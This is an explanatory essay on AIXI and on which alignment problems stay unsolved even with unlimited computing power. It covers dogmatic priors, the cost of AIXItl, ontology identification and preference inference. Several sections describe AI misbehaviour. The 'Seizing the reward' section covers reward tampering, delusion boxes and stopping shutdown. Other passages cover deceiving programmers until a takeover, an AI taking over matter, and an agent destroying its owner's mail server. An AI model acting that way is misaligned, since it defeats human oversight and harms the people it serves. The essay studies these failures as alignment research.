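The best results concern prediction. If the environment is computable and its shortest program is K bits long, the expected squared errors in AIXI's predictions add up to at most K × ln 2, however long the agent runs. Large errors must therefore eventually become rare. If K is 1,000, the limit is about 693. The choice of universal machine hardly matters here, because switching to another machine changes K by at most a fixed amount, roughly the length of a program that translates between the two.

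An agent also has to act, and it observes the consequences only of the actions it takes. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how badly this can go wrong. For any computable policy, however silly, it constructs a universal machine whose prior gives most of the weight to a world that behaves normally while the agent follows that policy, but gives no reward ever again once the agent departs from it. While the agent follows the policy, this world predicts exactly what the ordinary mixture of programs predicts, so no observation can count against it.

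A number ε in the construction sets the strength of the threat. With rewards scaled between 0 and 1, and ε = 0.1, the punishing world keeps a weight of 1/1.1, or about 0.91. Departing from the policy can then be worth at most 0.09, so AIXI follows the policy as long as it expects more than 0.1 from doing so. Suppose the task is to predict a string of bits, and the policy gets every third bit right and the others wrong. AIXI would keep earning 1/3 per bit, although it could earn 1/2 by tossing a coin. Leike and Hutter call this kind of prior a dogmatic prior. Another of their priors makes every action look equally good to an agent with a fixed lifetime, and *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds one that stops a time-limited version of AIXI from acting at all.

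These results undermine the claim that AIXI is optimal. Hutter had proved that no other agent does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in some. Leike and Hutter show that this is true of every agent, because for any rival, some environment rewards the agent and punishes the rival as soon as they act differently. AIXI also gets the highest possible score on Shane Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, which averages an agent's reward over all computable environments and gives simpler ones more weight. But which environments count as simple depends on the choice of universal machine, and with a suitable choice, an agent that does nothing can score as close to the maximum as one likes. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a theory of intelligence only relative to a choice of universal machine.

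It is hard to write a rule that excludes such strange machines. Suppose we accept only machines that can simulate some ordinary machine, and be simulated by it, with a short translator. The dogmatic machine passes this test if the policy is simple. With ε = 0.1, it needs just 4 extra bits to simulate the ordinary machine, and the translator in the other direction is short too. The rule also requires someone to pick the ordinary machine. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to find a natural universal machine by looking at how easily machines simulate one another, but the distribution he needed does not exist. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) objects to an earlier step, Legg and Hutter's use of Occam's razor to justify favouring simple environments.

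AIXI explores too little to overcome a bad prior. Tor Lattimore designed an agent, BayesExp, that explores more, and its average performance approaches the best possible whichever universal machine defines its prior. To do this, it has to take actions that it expects to be extremely damaging or dangerous, which would make it a poor choice for anyone who wants a safe machine.

### What it costs to run

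AIXI is defined without regard to how long a calculation takes. Hutter's example is a message encrypted with RSA, a common method whose public key is the product of two large primes. The procedure for reading the message is short, because it consists of finding the primes and then decrypting. AIXI therefore needs very little data to learn it, though on a real computer finding the primes could take longer than anyone can wait. Hutter regards this separation of data requirements from computation requirements as a key to the theory's elegance. It also means that anyone who wants to build something from the theory still has to solve the whole problem of computation.

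Hutter's first step towards a program that could run is AIXItl. The designer sets a maximum program length of l bits, a maximum of t steps per cycle, and a maximum proof length. The algorithm generates every string of the permitted proof length and keeps those that prove that some program never overestimates the reward it can get. It discards any program longer than l bits. In each cycle, it runs the remaining programs for up to t steps each. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of its reward, and AIXItl takes the action with the highest estimate. Without the proofs, a worthless program could determine the action in every cycle by outputting an enormous estimate.

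Each cycle takes on the order of t · 2^l steps. With l = 100 bits, enough for about twelve letters of text, there are about 10³⁰ programs. A computer performing 10¹⁸ steps a second would need about 40,000 years to run each of them for one step. Checking the proofs beforehand takes even longer, because they are typically much longer than the programs. AIXItl also excludes any program that acts well but has no short proof of its claims. Hutter acknowledges that a direct implementation could handle toy problems at best, but says he has reduced the AI problem to "(mere) computational questions."

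Veness and colleagues gave up generality to build an agent that ran on an ordinary workstation. It considers only models that predict the next bit from a limited number of recent bits, rather than all programs. It also samples some possible futures at random and concentrates on the promising ones, rather than examining them all. They tested it on eight small problems, including mazes, noughts and crosses against a random opponent, and a simplified poker with three cards. It learned to play all eight nearly perfectly and matched or beat two rival learning programs. Learning the poker took five million cycles of experience. In another problem, the agent has to listen for a tiger before choosing a door, and near-perfect play took 25,000 simulated futures and about 10 seconds for each move.

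Veness and colleagues also tried a version of Pacman in which the agent can see only nearby walls and whatever is in its line of sight. The agent learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill. This was a success for a program derived from an incomputable ideal. But they thought it unrealistic to expect the program to handle real images or sound, because the models it could use were too simple.

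Later work has not closed the gap. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) describes an agent that predicts the total reward following each action without first modelling the environment. The agent still bases its predictions on a universal class of hypotheses. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), brute-force approximations would need very rapidly growing computing power for steady gains in intelligence.

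### Seizing the reward

Even with a good universal machine and unlimited computing power, AIXI would not be aligned. It maximises the numbers that arrive on its reward channel, whatever the designer meant them to measure. Yudkowsky (2015) therefore introduces it as a recipe for an "(evil) superintelligent AI". *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives the example of an agent that modifies its reward sensor to always report 1.

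Suppose an agent earns a reward of 0.9 per cycle for honest work. Tampering with the sensor takes ten cycles, during which the agent earns nothing, and then it earns 1 per cycle. Over n cycles, it earns 0.9n from honest work or n − 10 from tampering, so tampering earns more if the agent plans more than 100 cycles ahead. AIXI can reach this conclusion without a concept of cheating, as long as it gives enough weight to programs in which tampering leads to high rewards. The argument does not rely on hostile programs in the Solomonoff prior.

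Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau generalised the argument with a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent rewrite its own observations. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) summarises their reasoning that a reward-maximising agent will use the box because it gets a constant reward of 1 with it and less on average without it. The paper also notes that their arguments look formal but are not complete proofs. Leike and Hutter's result gives another reason for caution, because a dogmatic prior could keep AIXI doing honest work as long as the work yielded enough reward. Whether AIXI tampers therefore depends partly on the universal machine that defines its prior, though nobody would want to rely on a threat that the designer had built into the prior.

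Hutter himself had expected sufficiently intelligent agents to manipulate or threaten the people who reward them. But he thought AIXI would probably resist hacking its own reward, much as most people avoid hard drugs, because hacking is unlikely to help it survive in the long run. This argument is persuasive only if hacking is bad for the agent's survival. An agent that could fix its reward at the maximum and then protect the equipment would do better by AIXI's formula than one that didn't hack its reward, and it would have a reason to stop people from switching it off.

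Proposals for aligned variants of AIXI often replace the reward with something else. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends the theory to a wide class of utility functions, which score whole histories of actions and observations. But a designer would still have to write a function that captures human interests, and an agent whose utility depends on its observations may be able to falsify those observations.

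### An agent outside its world

Hutter's private tape causes the other well-known failure. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't expect anything in the game to alter their mind. An AGI would run on a physical computer, which the agent or someone else could damage. AIXI can predict that dropping an anvil on that computer will make its camera go dark, but not that it will change how AIXI chooses its actions, because AIXI's formula assumes that it will keep using the same formula in every later cycle.

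AIXI cannot avoid this problem by including itself among the programs it considers, because no program can compute AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) shows how the same difficulty arises when two AIXI agents share a world. Each agent is part of the other's environment, and an environment containing AIXI isn't in the class that AIXI considers, so each agent assigns zero probability to its true environment.

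AIXI can represent its own death to some extent, although people sometimes say it cannot. Some programs in the Solomonoff prior stop producing output, so the probabilities of all possible next observations can add up to less than 1. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the missing probability as the agent's chance of dying. They prove that the agent treats death exactly like a state that gives a reward of 0 forever. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, an agent that knows its environment will avoid certain death. If the designer subtracts 1 from every reward, so that they lie between −1 and 0, the same agent will seek death, because 0 is now the best it can get. In ordinary reinforcement learning, such a shift would not change the agent's behaviour.

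AIXI also judges danger poorly, because it has only ever seen itself survive. Suppose it gives equal weight to two hypotheses, one on which it is safe and one on which it has a 10% chance of dying in each cycle. If it survives 20 cycles, the weight of the dangerous hypothesis falls to 11%, because the chance of surviving that long under that hypothesis is only 0.9²⁰, or 12%. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying on the path it is following goes to zero, whatever the real chance is, though it may still consider other actions deadly. AIXI can't learn from experience to avoid a danger that gives no warning. Hutter had already noted that a robot may work perfectly until its battery runs out, so it would need some built-in ability to look after itself.

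The most direct repair is to have the agent predict its own actions by the same rules as its observations. Wyeth and Hutter call the result joint AIXI. Researchers had generally assumed that it would fail, but nobody had proved it. Wyeth and Hutter show that in about the simplest possible world, where the environment repeats each action back to the agent, some sequences of actions prevent joint AIXI from ever reliably learning to predict the repetition. Rescaling the agent's probabilities so that they add up to 1 fixes the problem in worlds without chance events. The failure also requires an adversary to pick the actions. In practice joint AIXI would pick its own, and nobody knows whether it would ever pick a sequence that causes the failure.

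Wyeth and Hutter think more highly of reflective AIXI, which researchers at MIRI developed in 2015. It uses an imaginary device called a reflective oracle, which answers questions about programs that may consult the same oracle. This makes the agent no harder to compute than the worlds it considers, so it can consider worlds that contain agents like itself. An ordinary computer can also approximate it by repeatedly improving its answer, although this may take impossibly long. Wyeth and Hutter see the agent's unbounded computing power as a serious limitation. It isn't clear how an agent with no shortage of computing power would reason about improving itself. Theorists are still working on reflective oracles, most recently in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026), but this work concerns how an agent can model itself and would not make it care about people.

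### Did AIXI help anyone build a real system?

The best evidence that it did is Shane Legg's career. He wrote his doctoral thesis under Hutter and later co-founded DeepMind, whose founders, according to Soares, counted the thesis among the signs that it was time to work on AGI. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter propose a measure of intelligence and trace the idea to AIXI. Legg was still working on the measure at DeepMind in 2011. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) try to turn it into a practical test, and argue that without a precise definition of intelligence, people who want to build AGI cannot reliably measure progress. Joel Veness and David Silver, who both helped develop the Monte Carlo agent, also joined DeepMind. Silver led the work on AlphaGo, which beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016.

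The methods, however, did not come from AIXI. Researchers had the main ingredients of deep learning, including the standard way of training neural networks, by the end of the 1980s, more than ten years before Hutter published. The Toronto group whose network won the 2012 image recognition contest did not need AIXI. AlphaGo planned by sampling possible futures, as the Monte Carlo agent did, but both programs took this technique from earlier work, much of it on computer Go. DeepMind's programs used neural networks to learn from images, which the Monte Carlo agent's simple models could not have done.

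Today's language models somewhat resemble AIXI, which combines prediction with the pursuit of reward. Developers train a network to predict text and then train it further with rewards. But people were building predictors and reward learners long before AIXI, so the resemblance could have arisen without the theory's influence. AIXI probably encouraged a few important people to take general intelligence seriously and gave them a way to talk about it. That connection is much weaker than the one between Shannon's perfect player and Deep Blue. Nobody has a proof, like the one for alpha-beta pruning, that connects a large trained network to AIXI.

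## Which parts of alignment stay unsolved even with unlimited computing power?

AIXI can pursue only a high total on its reward channel. People usually want a machine to change something in the world, and nobody knows how to give an idealised agent even a very simple goal of that sort. The standard example is filling the universe with as much diamond as possible. In his essay for MIRI, Soares imagines a computer the size of Jupiter, connected to the internet and to robotic factories and laboratories, and asks how someone would program it to do this.

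Yudkowsky (2015), in *Diamond maximizer*, chose diamond because it has a precise physical definition, so any remaining difficulty cannot come from the complexity of human values. *Diamond maximizer* defines a carbon atom as any nucleus with six protons, and counts the atom as diamond while it is bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms. The score is the total time all atoms spend in this state. A one-carat stone contains about 10²² carbon atoms, so each year it survives adds about 10²² atom-years to the score.

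In the simplest version of the problem, the agent runs on a hypercomputer that nothing in the world can damage, and it meets no other agents like itself. These assumptions set aside the problems of embedded agents, including how an agent could safely rewrite its own code. The main remaining difficulty is connecting the definition of diamond to whatever the agent uses as a model of the world.

### Finding carbon inside a program

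A programmer might weigh the diamonds and reward AIXI for every gram, but AIXI may get more reward by seizing the reward channel. Asking for pictures of diamonds fails in the same way. *Ontology identification problem*, a page from the online reference work Arbital, points out that AIXI could build a machine that takes over its webcam and shows it pictures of diamonds. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, expect that punishing the agent for such attempts would only give it a reason to deceive its programmers until it could take control permanently.

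Scoring the agent's actions as well as its observations would help only if the programmer knew in advance which series of actions produce a fake. So the score has to depend on the world itself. Soares divides the agent's work into building a model of the world, predicting what would happen under each plan, and ranking the predicted outcomes by how much diamond they contain. AIXI's method of considering every program can predict what the agent will observe, but the agent has to look inside the programs to rank outcomes by diamond.

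Suppose a box has room for ten diamonds, and a light on it shines whenever at least one is inside. One program predicts the light by storing the number of diamonds, n, and printing 1 if n is above 0. Another stores the number of empty places, e, and prints 1 if e is below 10. The two programs always make the same predictions, but to count diamonds, the agent must read n from the first and calculate 10 − e from the second. Neither program has a label explaining what its stored number represents. Each has only bits in memory, and their meaning depends on how the rest of the program uses them.

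AIXI also considers much stranger programs, such as an example on Arbital that simulates a whole universe, in which an advanced civilisation evolves and works out what AIXI will see next. A function that counts diamonds would have to find the civilisation and decode its thoughts, which would help only if somebody there had estimated how much diamond AIXI's world contains. An unlimited computer could try every possible rule for reading programs, but it would still need a way to recognise the right one.

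One proposed remedy is to restrict the agent to models whose parts people can inspect. In a causal network, the agent could look for whatever causes pictures of diamonds, or for a structure, such as things bonded to four similar things in a tetrahedron. Both methods can find several candidates. The causes of a diamond picture, for example, include the lamp and the photographer as well as the stone. Arbital suggests the agent then ask its programmers which one they meant. But it would first have to find the programmers in its model, which may be as hard as finding the diamonds.

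### When the agent's physics changes

A goal that fits an agent's first model of the world may not fit its next one. Arbital describes a variant of AIXI whose programmers know about atoms but not about nuclei. Every hypothesis it considers is a simulated universe of indivisible atoms, where the number 6 marks a carbon atom and a list shows which atoms it is bonded to. The agent can then easily find diamond by counting the 6s bonded to exactly four other 6s.

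Then the agent sees experiments that reveal the nucleus. The simplest universe of indivisible atoms that can explain these experiments contains an enormous computer, made of such atoms, which simulates quantum physics and sends the results to the agent's webcam. The agent now tries to increase the amount of diamond in the universe outside this imaginary computer. Nobody knows what it would do in our universe as a result.

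Letting the agent consider quantum physics would not be enough, because someone would also have to extend the goal. Suppose the agent gives a probability of 0.999999 to a world of quantum fields, where it finds no indivisible carbon and the score is always 0. It gives the other 0.000001 to the world with the enormous computer, where action a produces an amount of diamond D(a). The expected score of action a is

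0.999999 × 0 + 0.000001 × D(a)

The agent therefore chooses the action with the highest D(a), exactly as it would if it were certain that the enormous computer existed.

On learning about protons, a person who cared about diamonds would conclude that carbon atoms had always had nuclei with six protons, and would go on caring about diamonds. Arbital calls this step utility rebinding and has no formula for it. Rebinding is difficult partly because it can raise new questions about what the goal was. Carbon-14 has eight neutrons instead of the usual six, and someone who wrote the goal before anyone knew about neutrons would have had no opinion on whether a crystal of it is diamond. Yudkowsky's definition, which allows any number of neutrons, counts it. Arbital compares this to the question of how much to care about chimpanzees, whose brains have some but not all of the parts that make people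 matter to us.

Ontology identification is the problem of finding where the goal's terms appear in the agent's model. An ontology is the set of things that exist according to a model. An agent would probably face this problem long before it discovered new physics. It would think about wings when designing an aeroplane and about atoms when doing chemistry, and would change its model whenever it found a more efficient way to represent something.

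Peter de Blanc of the Singularity Institute had already tried to automate the translation in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). He considers an agent that replaces one small model with another, and looks for a map that gives each state in the new model a probability of corresponding to each state in the old one. The score of a new state is then the average of the old scores, weighted by those probabilities.

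To choose the map, he also needs a second map in the reverse direction. He translates a state from the new model into the old one, predicts the result of an action there, and translates the result back. A good pair of maps makes this prediction match the new model's prediction as closely as possible. The predictions must also match as closely as possible when he starts from the old model, and so must the two models' predictions of what the agent would see in each state.

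In his example, the agent believes a corridor has four places and wants to stand at its right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five places. De Blanc's program searched for the best maps from random starting points, and the best of ten runs gave the correspondence below. The last column applies the same map to a different goal.

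| Place in the new corridor | Place in the old corridor | Score if the goal is the right-hand end | Score if the goal is the second place from the left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | about 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent goes to the new right-hand end, as most people would expect. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says that it would take too much computation for large models. Unlimited computing power would remove the computational problem, but the method works by matching the structure of the two models, and a theory of atoms may have much less in common with a theory of quantum fields than one corridor has with another. Even in the corridor, the programmer might have wanted the agent three steps from the left-hand end because there was a power socket there. The agent should then stand at place 4, but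 it could not learn this from either model.

A commenter on Arbital's page blamed the diamond example for the difficulty, because it tempts people to write the goal directly into a model of the world. The commenter thought any workable design would learn what "diamond" or "programmer" refers to from its observations, and could keep using the same method after its model of physics changed. The commenter still saw a real problem in getting agents to care about things in the world. Learning would remove the need for a hand-written definition, but the agent would have to draw the right conclusions from what people say and do.

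### Inferring what people want from everything they do

In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano imagines a machine with unlimited computing power and perfect data about a person, in the form of a table showing what that person would do after any possible sequence of observations. The machine has to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants, a problem Christiano considers wide open.

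Human error keeps part of alignment unsolved even with unlimited computing power. If a machine predicts a chess player perfectly and copies the predictions, it plays exactly as well as the player. To play better on the player's behalf, it has to identify the player's mistakes, which aren't marked in a table of the player's moves. Researchers usually judge a model of human behaviour by how accurately it predicts, but a perfectly accurate model reproduces the mistakes too. Assuming that people choose well apart from some random noise may be good enough for a narrow task such as driving across town, but Christiano doubts that it is good enough for designing a city or running a company.

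Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) state this worry mathematically in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They model a person as a reward function R, which scores actions in each situation, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The machine is given the person's behaviour, p(R), and has to work out p and R separately.

Suppose Anna always drinks tea at home and coffee at work. Here are three explanations:

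| Explanation | Reward at home | Reward at work | How Anna chooses | What a machine serving R would bring her at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect planner with reward R | tea 1, coffee 0 | tea 0, coffee 1 | takes the highest reward | tea |
| Perverse planner with reward −R | tea −1, coffee 0 | tea 0, coffee −1 | takes the lowest reward | coffee |
| Fixed habit with no reward | 0 for both | 0 for both | always tea at home and coffee at work | either |

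All three explanations predict the same behaviour for ever. Someone who knew Anna might prefer a fourth that fits equally well, for example that she likes coffee best everywhere but is half asleep at home and reaches for whatever is nearest.

Every possible reward function fits the observed behaviour, because it can be paired with a planner that ignores rewards and produces that behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann combine this with an earlier result by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the machine does, some reward function compatible with everything it knows would leave it short of the best possible result by at least half of the worst possible shortfall.

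Economists and computer scientists already knew of milder ambiguities. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that behaviour does not reveal a unique combination of rewards, beliefs and patience without further restrictions. In a standard model, people choose better options more often, according to the rule

ln(π(a) / π(a′)) = Q(a) − Q(a′)

where π(a) is the probability of choosing action a, and Q(a) is its total value, including later consequences. If someone chooses tea 73% of the time and coffee 27%, the values differ by about 1. They could be 1 and 0, or 101 and 100. Beliefs add another ambiguity. Someone who carries an umbrella might expect rain with probability 0.5 and put the cost of getting wet at 2, or expect it with probability 0.1 and put the cost at 10. Either way the expected cost is 1.

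Adding 100 to every value is harmless because it doesn't change which option is best. The machine can resolve other ambiguities by observing a perfectly rational person in enough different environments. But more observation cannot help with Anna, because the machine can already predict what she would do in every situation.

### Why simplicity does not break the tie

When several theories fit the data, scientists often prefer the simplest, and the Solomonoff prior makes this preference exact. Armstrong and Mindermann show that it still isn't enough for the machine to infer what Anna wants from her behaviour. With a few more instructions, the shortest program that describes any planner and reward matching her behaviour can run the planner on the reward, record the resulting behaviour, and output it as a fixed habit with no reward. The habit is therefore at most slightly more complex than the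 simplest explanation of any kind. The same method gives an explanation in which Anna is perfectly rational and wants only to do exactly what she does.

Reversing the signs adds just as little complexity. If −p is the planner that responds to any reward as p would respond to the opposite reward, then −p applied to −R gives the same behaviour as p applied to R. This is true of every pair of planner and reward, including the correct one, so we can hardly use simplicity to distinguish what Anna wants from its exact opposite.

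The Solomonoff prior still gives an explanation slightly less weight if it needs a few extra instructions. But, as with AIXI, which explanation needs them depends on the programming language, and in some languages the perverse planner is the simpler one. Taking running time into account doesn't help, because the habit runs about as fast as any program that produces the behaviour. Ruling out the known bad explanations by hand doesn't help either, because others remain, such as treating some of Anna's life as habit and the rest as perfectly rational.

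Armstrong and Mindermann prove that, in any reasonable language, the bad explanations are among the simplest, but they only conjecture that the sensible explanation is not. Their evidence is how complicated human error is. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of what people want would have to say how large each such bias is. People from different cultures also disagree about what is rational, and the same person's view changes with the order of the questions.

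This evidence makes it likely that a sensible explanation is long, but it could still be the shortest one. A brain is complicated too, and perhaps the most compact description of what Anna does refers to her wants and biases. A similar argument may also count against using simplicity in physics, which few people take as a reason to stop using it there. Physicists explain events with laws and a starting state, and one could always replace these with an empty starting state and a law listing everything that will ever happen.

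But a physicist who chose the list would still predict everything that happens, whereas a machine that divides Anna's behaviour wrongly can predict her perfectly and still bring her the wrong drink. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* makes the related point that learning theory offers some justification for preferring simple hypotheses, but that the relevance of simplicity to decision making in general is unclear. The problem of reversed signs remains even if the conjecture is false.

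### Adding assumptions about error

People can work out what others want, and they often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions, beyond simplicity, that they could not have learned from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions and hope that a small set of them would let a machine infer the rest.

Much recent work tries out such assumptions. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers someone who is still learning to act well and whose average losses from bad choices shrink towards zero. In general, an observer can discover only this person's preferred action in each situation. The observer could therefore bring Anna tea, but couldn't decide what she should have when the tea runs out. If the observer also assumes that the learner chooses better options more often, according to the rule above, the paper can put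 an upper limit on the error in the inferred rewards. However, the learner would need to know the exact value of every action to follow that rule perfectly, and real people don't.

Another approach is to assume that people make mistakes because paying attention is costly. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) uses a set of linear inequalities to test whether someone's choices fit this assumption. The inequalities allow a range of possible utilities and attention costs rather than a single answer. This avoids false precision, but every utility in the range still depends on the assumption about attention.

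Evidence from inside the mind could also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand, Bob is betting very confidently, and she calls. Perhaps she wants his money and thinks she will probably win because her hand is strong. Or perhaps she wants to seduce him by letting him win, and his confidence has convinced her that he will win. In this hand the two goals are exact opposites. If Alice were a computer program, one could check whether she based her decision on her cards or on Bob's manner.

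But this works only if the observer knows which part of Alice represents the cards. Finding the cards in Alice's head is much like finding carbon in AIXI's programs, so solving the second problem by looking inside her head requires solving the first.

Some researchers doubt that there is a reward function to find. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) explains human behaviour as the completion of patterns learned from society, with no built-in utility maximisation. In this theory, people construct their preferences from memory, identity and social context. The paper claims that Occam's razor favours this theory over theories of rational choice because it needs only one mechanism. Its account seems similar to the third row of Anna's table, with much more psychology. If the theory is right, Anna has no true reward function for a machine to find.

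*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further and concludes that nobody can express human values as a mathematically defined utility function, because those values are too complex and mostly implicit. That conclusion is too strong as stated, since a neural network with billions of numbers is also a mathematical function. The paper's better reason is that evolution produced our sense of good and bad in pieces, at different times and for different purposes, and different situations bring out different pieces. Writing a single function would therefore require settling conflicts that people have never settled.

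### Have language models solved the diamond problem?

When Soares and Yudkowsky wrote about diamond in 2015, no program could discuss it sensibly. Today's language models can describe diamond's crystal structure, its isotopes and its uses in jewellery and drilling. They learned the concept from text, without anyone writing a definition.

A model that encodes thousands of facts about diamond makes ontology identification look much less hopeless. It has a good chance of identifying diamond in an unfamiliar description of the world, because few other things would fit all of those facts. New physics might be manageable for the same reason. In modern physics, Newton's mechanics still holds approximately for large, slow objects, and someone who knows both theories can translate between them. A language model could also help write a careful specification, with rules for impurities, damaged crystals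 and carbon-14, and a crystallographer could check it.

Language models also have evidence about human error that Anna's table lacks. People often write that they forgot something, lost their temper, or wish they had chosen differently. In Armstrong and Mindermann's framework, such remarks are just more behaviour, and a perverse planner would produce them too. But we can reasonably assume that people usually mean what they say about their wishes, and the theorem shows that some normative assumption of this kind is needed. A machine can therefore learn from text many of the judgements that people use to understand one another.

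Being able to recognise diamond does not make an agent pursue it. A developer can use a language model to score plans by how much diamond they would produce, and have a powerful search choose the highest-scoring plan. Suppose the model scores almost every plan correctly, but one plan in a million is bad and still scores higher than any real diamond factory. More computing power then makes failure more likely, because the search can examine more plans. Someone who examines a thousand plans has about a 0.1% chance of encountering such a plan, but a search through a billion will encounter about a thousand of them and choose one.

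The developer could try to make the scores more reliable. Results in image recognition are somewhat encouraging, since researchers have trained classifiers that are harder to fool. When a picture of a dog is altered until such a classifier labels it a cat, the picture often starts to look like a cat. Nobody has shown that this would hold against an optimiser much more capable than the people who trained the classifier.

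Alternatively, the developer could train the agent itself to want diamonds. In 2022 Alex Turner sketched such a scheme, in which early rewards give the agent a lasting attachment to diamond. But this training would probably also give the agent other drives, and the drives would sometimes conflict. Turner's scheme gives no strong reason to expect that an agent that thought over these conflicts would decide to make as much diamond as possible. It might just keep a few diamonds around, which would be a kind of success but would not solve the problem Soares posed.

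Current AI systems can understand a request and still act badly on it. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a language-model agent that destroyed its own mail server while trying to keep a secret for someone other than its owner. It could have asked that person to change their password instead. The agent had a usable idea of secrecy but overlooked that its owner would lose the mail server too. This is a single case, and poor foresight explains it at least as well as a wrong goal does, so a more capable agent might not repeat it.

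A model's own choices are also an unreliable substitute for human ones. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in an Open-Ended Task* (2026) found that models and people select different goals, and warns against using models in place of human survey respondents. A model may still be able to describe what people would choose, but a developer has to ask it for that description and build an agent that acts on it.

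### What more computing power cannot provide

Computing power is most useful when a program can check its own answers. Shannon's ideal player can search every line of play because the rules define checkmate, and Wentworth can treat prediction as easy because a machine can compare its predictions with what happens. All three explanations of Anna's behaviour pass every such check, so a larger computer couldn't choose between them. That choice requires an assumption about how people make mistakes, and more predictions of Anna's behaviour can't show whether the assumption is true.

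Finding diamond inside a model is a less clear-cut case. People can test a rule for reading the model on stones they have examined, which eliminates many bad rules. But two rules can agree on every stone people can examine and disagree about a factory on another planet, and the agent can't work out which rule its programmers intended just by having a faster computer. If the programmers had no intention about a case, as with carbon-14 before anyone knew about neutrons, somebody has to decide whether it counts as diamond.

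Language models have helped with both problems more than a hypercomputer would, because they draw on what people have written about diamonds, wishes and mistakes. They have helped less with getting an agent to pursue the right thing under a powerful search. Extra computing power does harm in that case unless the goal is already correct, because it helps the agent find any errors in the goal.

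## How far have alignment proposals that assume unlimited computing power got?

Nobody has fully designed an aligned AI, even for a hypercomputer, but theorists have worked out some of the parts. Paul Christiano and Tamsin Leake each defined a goal in terms of what a person would decide if given a very long time to think. A group at MIRI found a computable way to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, which an agent with such a goal would need. Michael Cohen and his colleagues designed a variant of AIXI that, if one unproved assumption holds, eventually has no incentive to affect the world outside its room.

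### A goal that nobody can calculate

A machine can't tell what a person wants from their behaviour unless it assumes something about how they make mistakes. *A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) leaves this problem to a simulated person. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "indirect normativity" to mean giving a machine a way to find the right goal instead of the goal itself.

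Christiano defines the AI's goal using two parts, H and T. H is a mathematical model of one person's brain, found by a brute-force search for a program that explains a set of brain scans. T is a computer with unlimited memory and time. H uses T to run any programs it chooses, for as long as it chooses, and then outputs a number. The AI's goal is to maximize that number.

The AI can affect the number even though H never meets it. H can use T to simulate universes like ours, find the AI in them, and see what its actions led to. H can then output a high number if the AI did well and a low one if it did badly. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* gives a shorter version, which defines the value of a world as how good the page's author would judge that world to be after an idealised process of reflection.

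An agent may be able to learn something about the result of this calculation even though nobody will ever run it. For example, nobody can write out 7 raised to the power of a googol, since it has more digits than the visible universe has atoms, but its last digit must be 1, because 7⁴ ends in 1 and a googol is a multiple of 4. In the debate under Christiano's *formalizing value extrapolation* (2012), a supporter made the same point about H and T, arguing that the AI only has to reason about what the program would probably output and doesn't have to run it.

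To do that, the AI has to guess that H would behave like the people it can observe, that H would finish, and that H's values would survive the experience. It also has to guess what H would approve of. Christiano hoped that if people can tell that H would object to torture, an AI as clever as people could tell too, perhaps by watching or asking them.

A commenter tested this hope by supposing that the definition contained a cryptographic hash of the brain scans instead of the scans themselves. A hash is a code that anyone can calculate from the data but nobody can feasibly turn back into the data. If the hash is long enough to identify the scans uniquely, a computer with unlimited power can find them by trying every possible set until one matches. H is then the same person as before and outputs the same number. People who knew where the hash came from could still say that torture probably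 lowers the number, but an AI that had only the formula could not say this unless it broke the hash.

This is a serious objection because the two definitions, though equivalent for an unlimited computer, are very different for the agent that has to use them. Christiano's version includes the scans, but the commenter still doubted that an AI with about enough computing power to simulate a brain could turn raw scans into a usable model of a person.

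Inside the imagined room, H might also accidentally start a program that never ends, in which case U, the final number, never comes out. Christiano could have T stop any program after a million years, but H will eventually want to run longer ones, and no general rule can distinguish very slow programs from endless ones. Someone suggested giving T a device that solves the halting problem. That would make T a hypercomputer and would make U somewhat harder to reason about.

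H is also a lone person with unlimited power and no deadline. Christiano expected H to begin by creating a pleasant place to live and a community of simulated colleagues. Critics replied that H might invent an attractive companion and put off the work forever, or change so much that H's final values had little to do with the original person's. Christiano noted that H would soon realise that the situation was hypothetical, and might change their mind about how much hypothetical people matter. H might even decide to favour the simulated people over the biological ones. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* objects that any model of a brain contains errors. Small errors might not matter over an afternoon, but they could build up over the thousands of years that H may spend thinking.

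Meanwhile, the real AI has to act before it knows much about U, and it might take over most of the world's matter to estimate U better. One participant thought this unlikely to end badly, since an AI that could work out that U favours a takeover could probably also work out that the takeover should be gentle. He worried more that, with a realistic amount of computing power, the AI would not manage to do anything.

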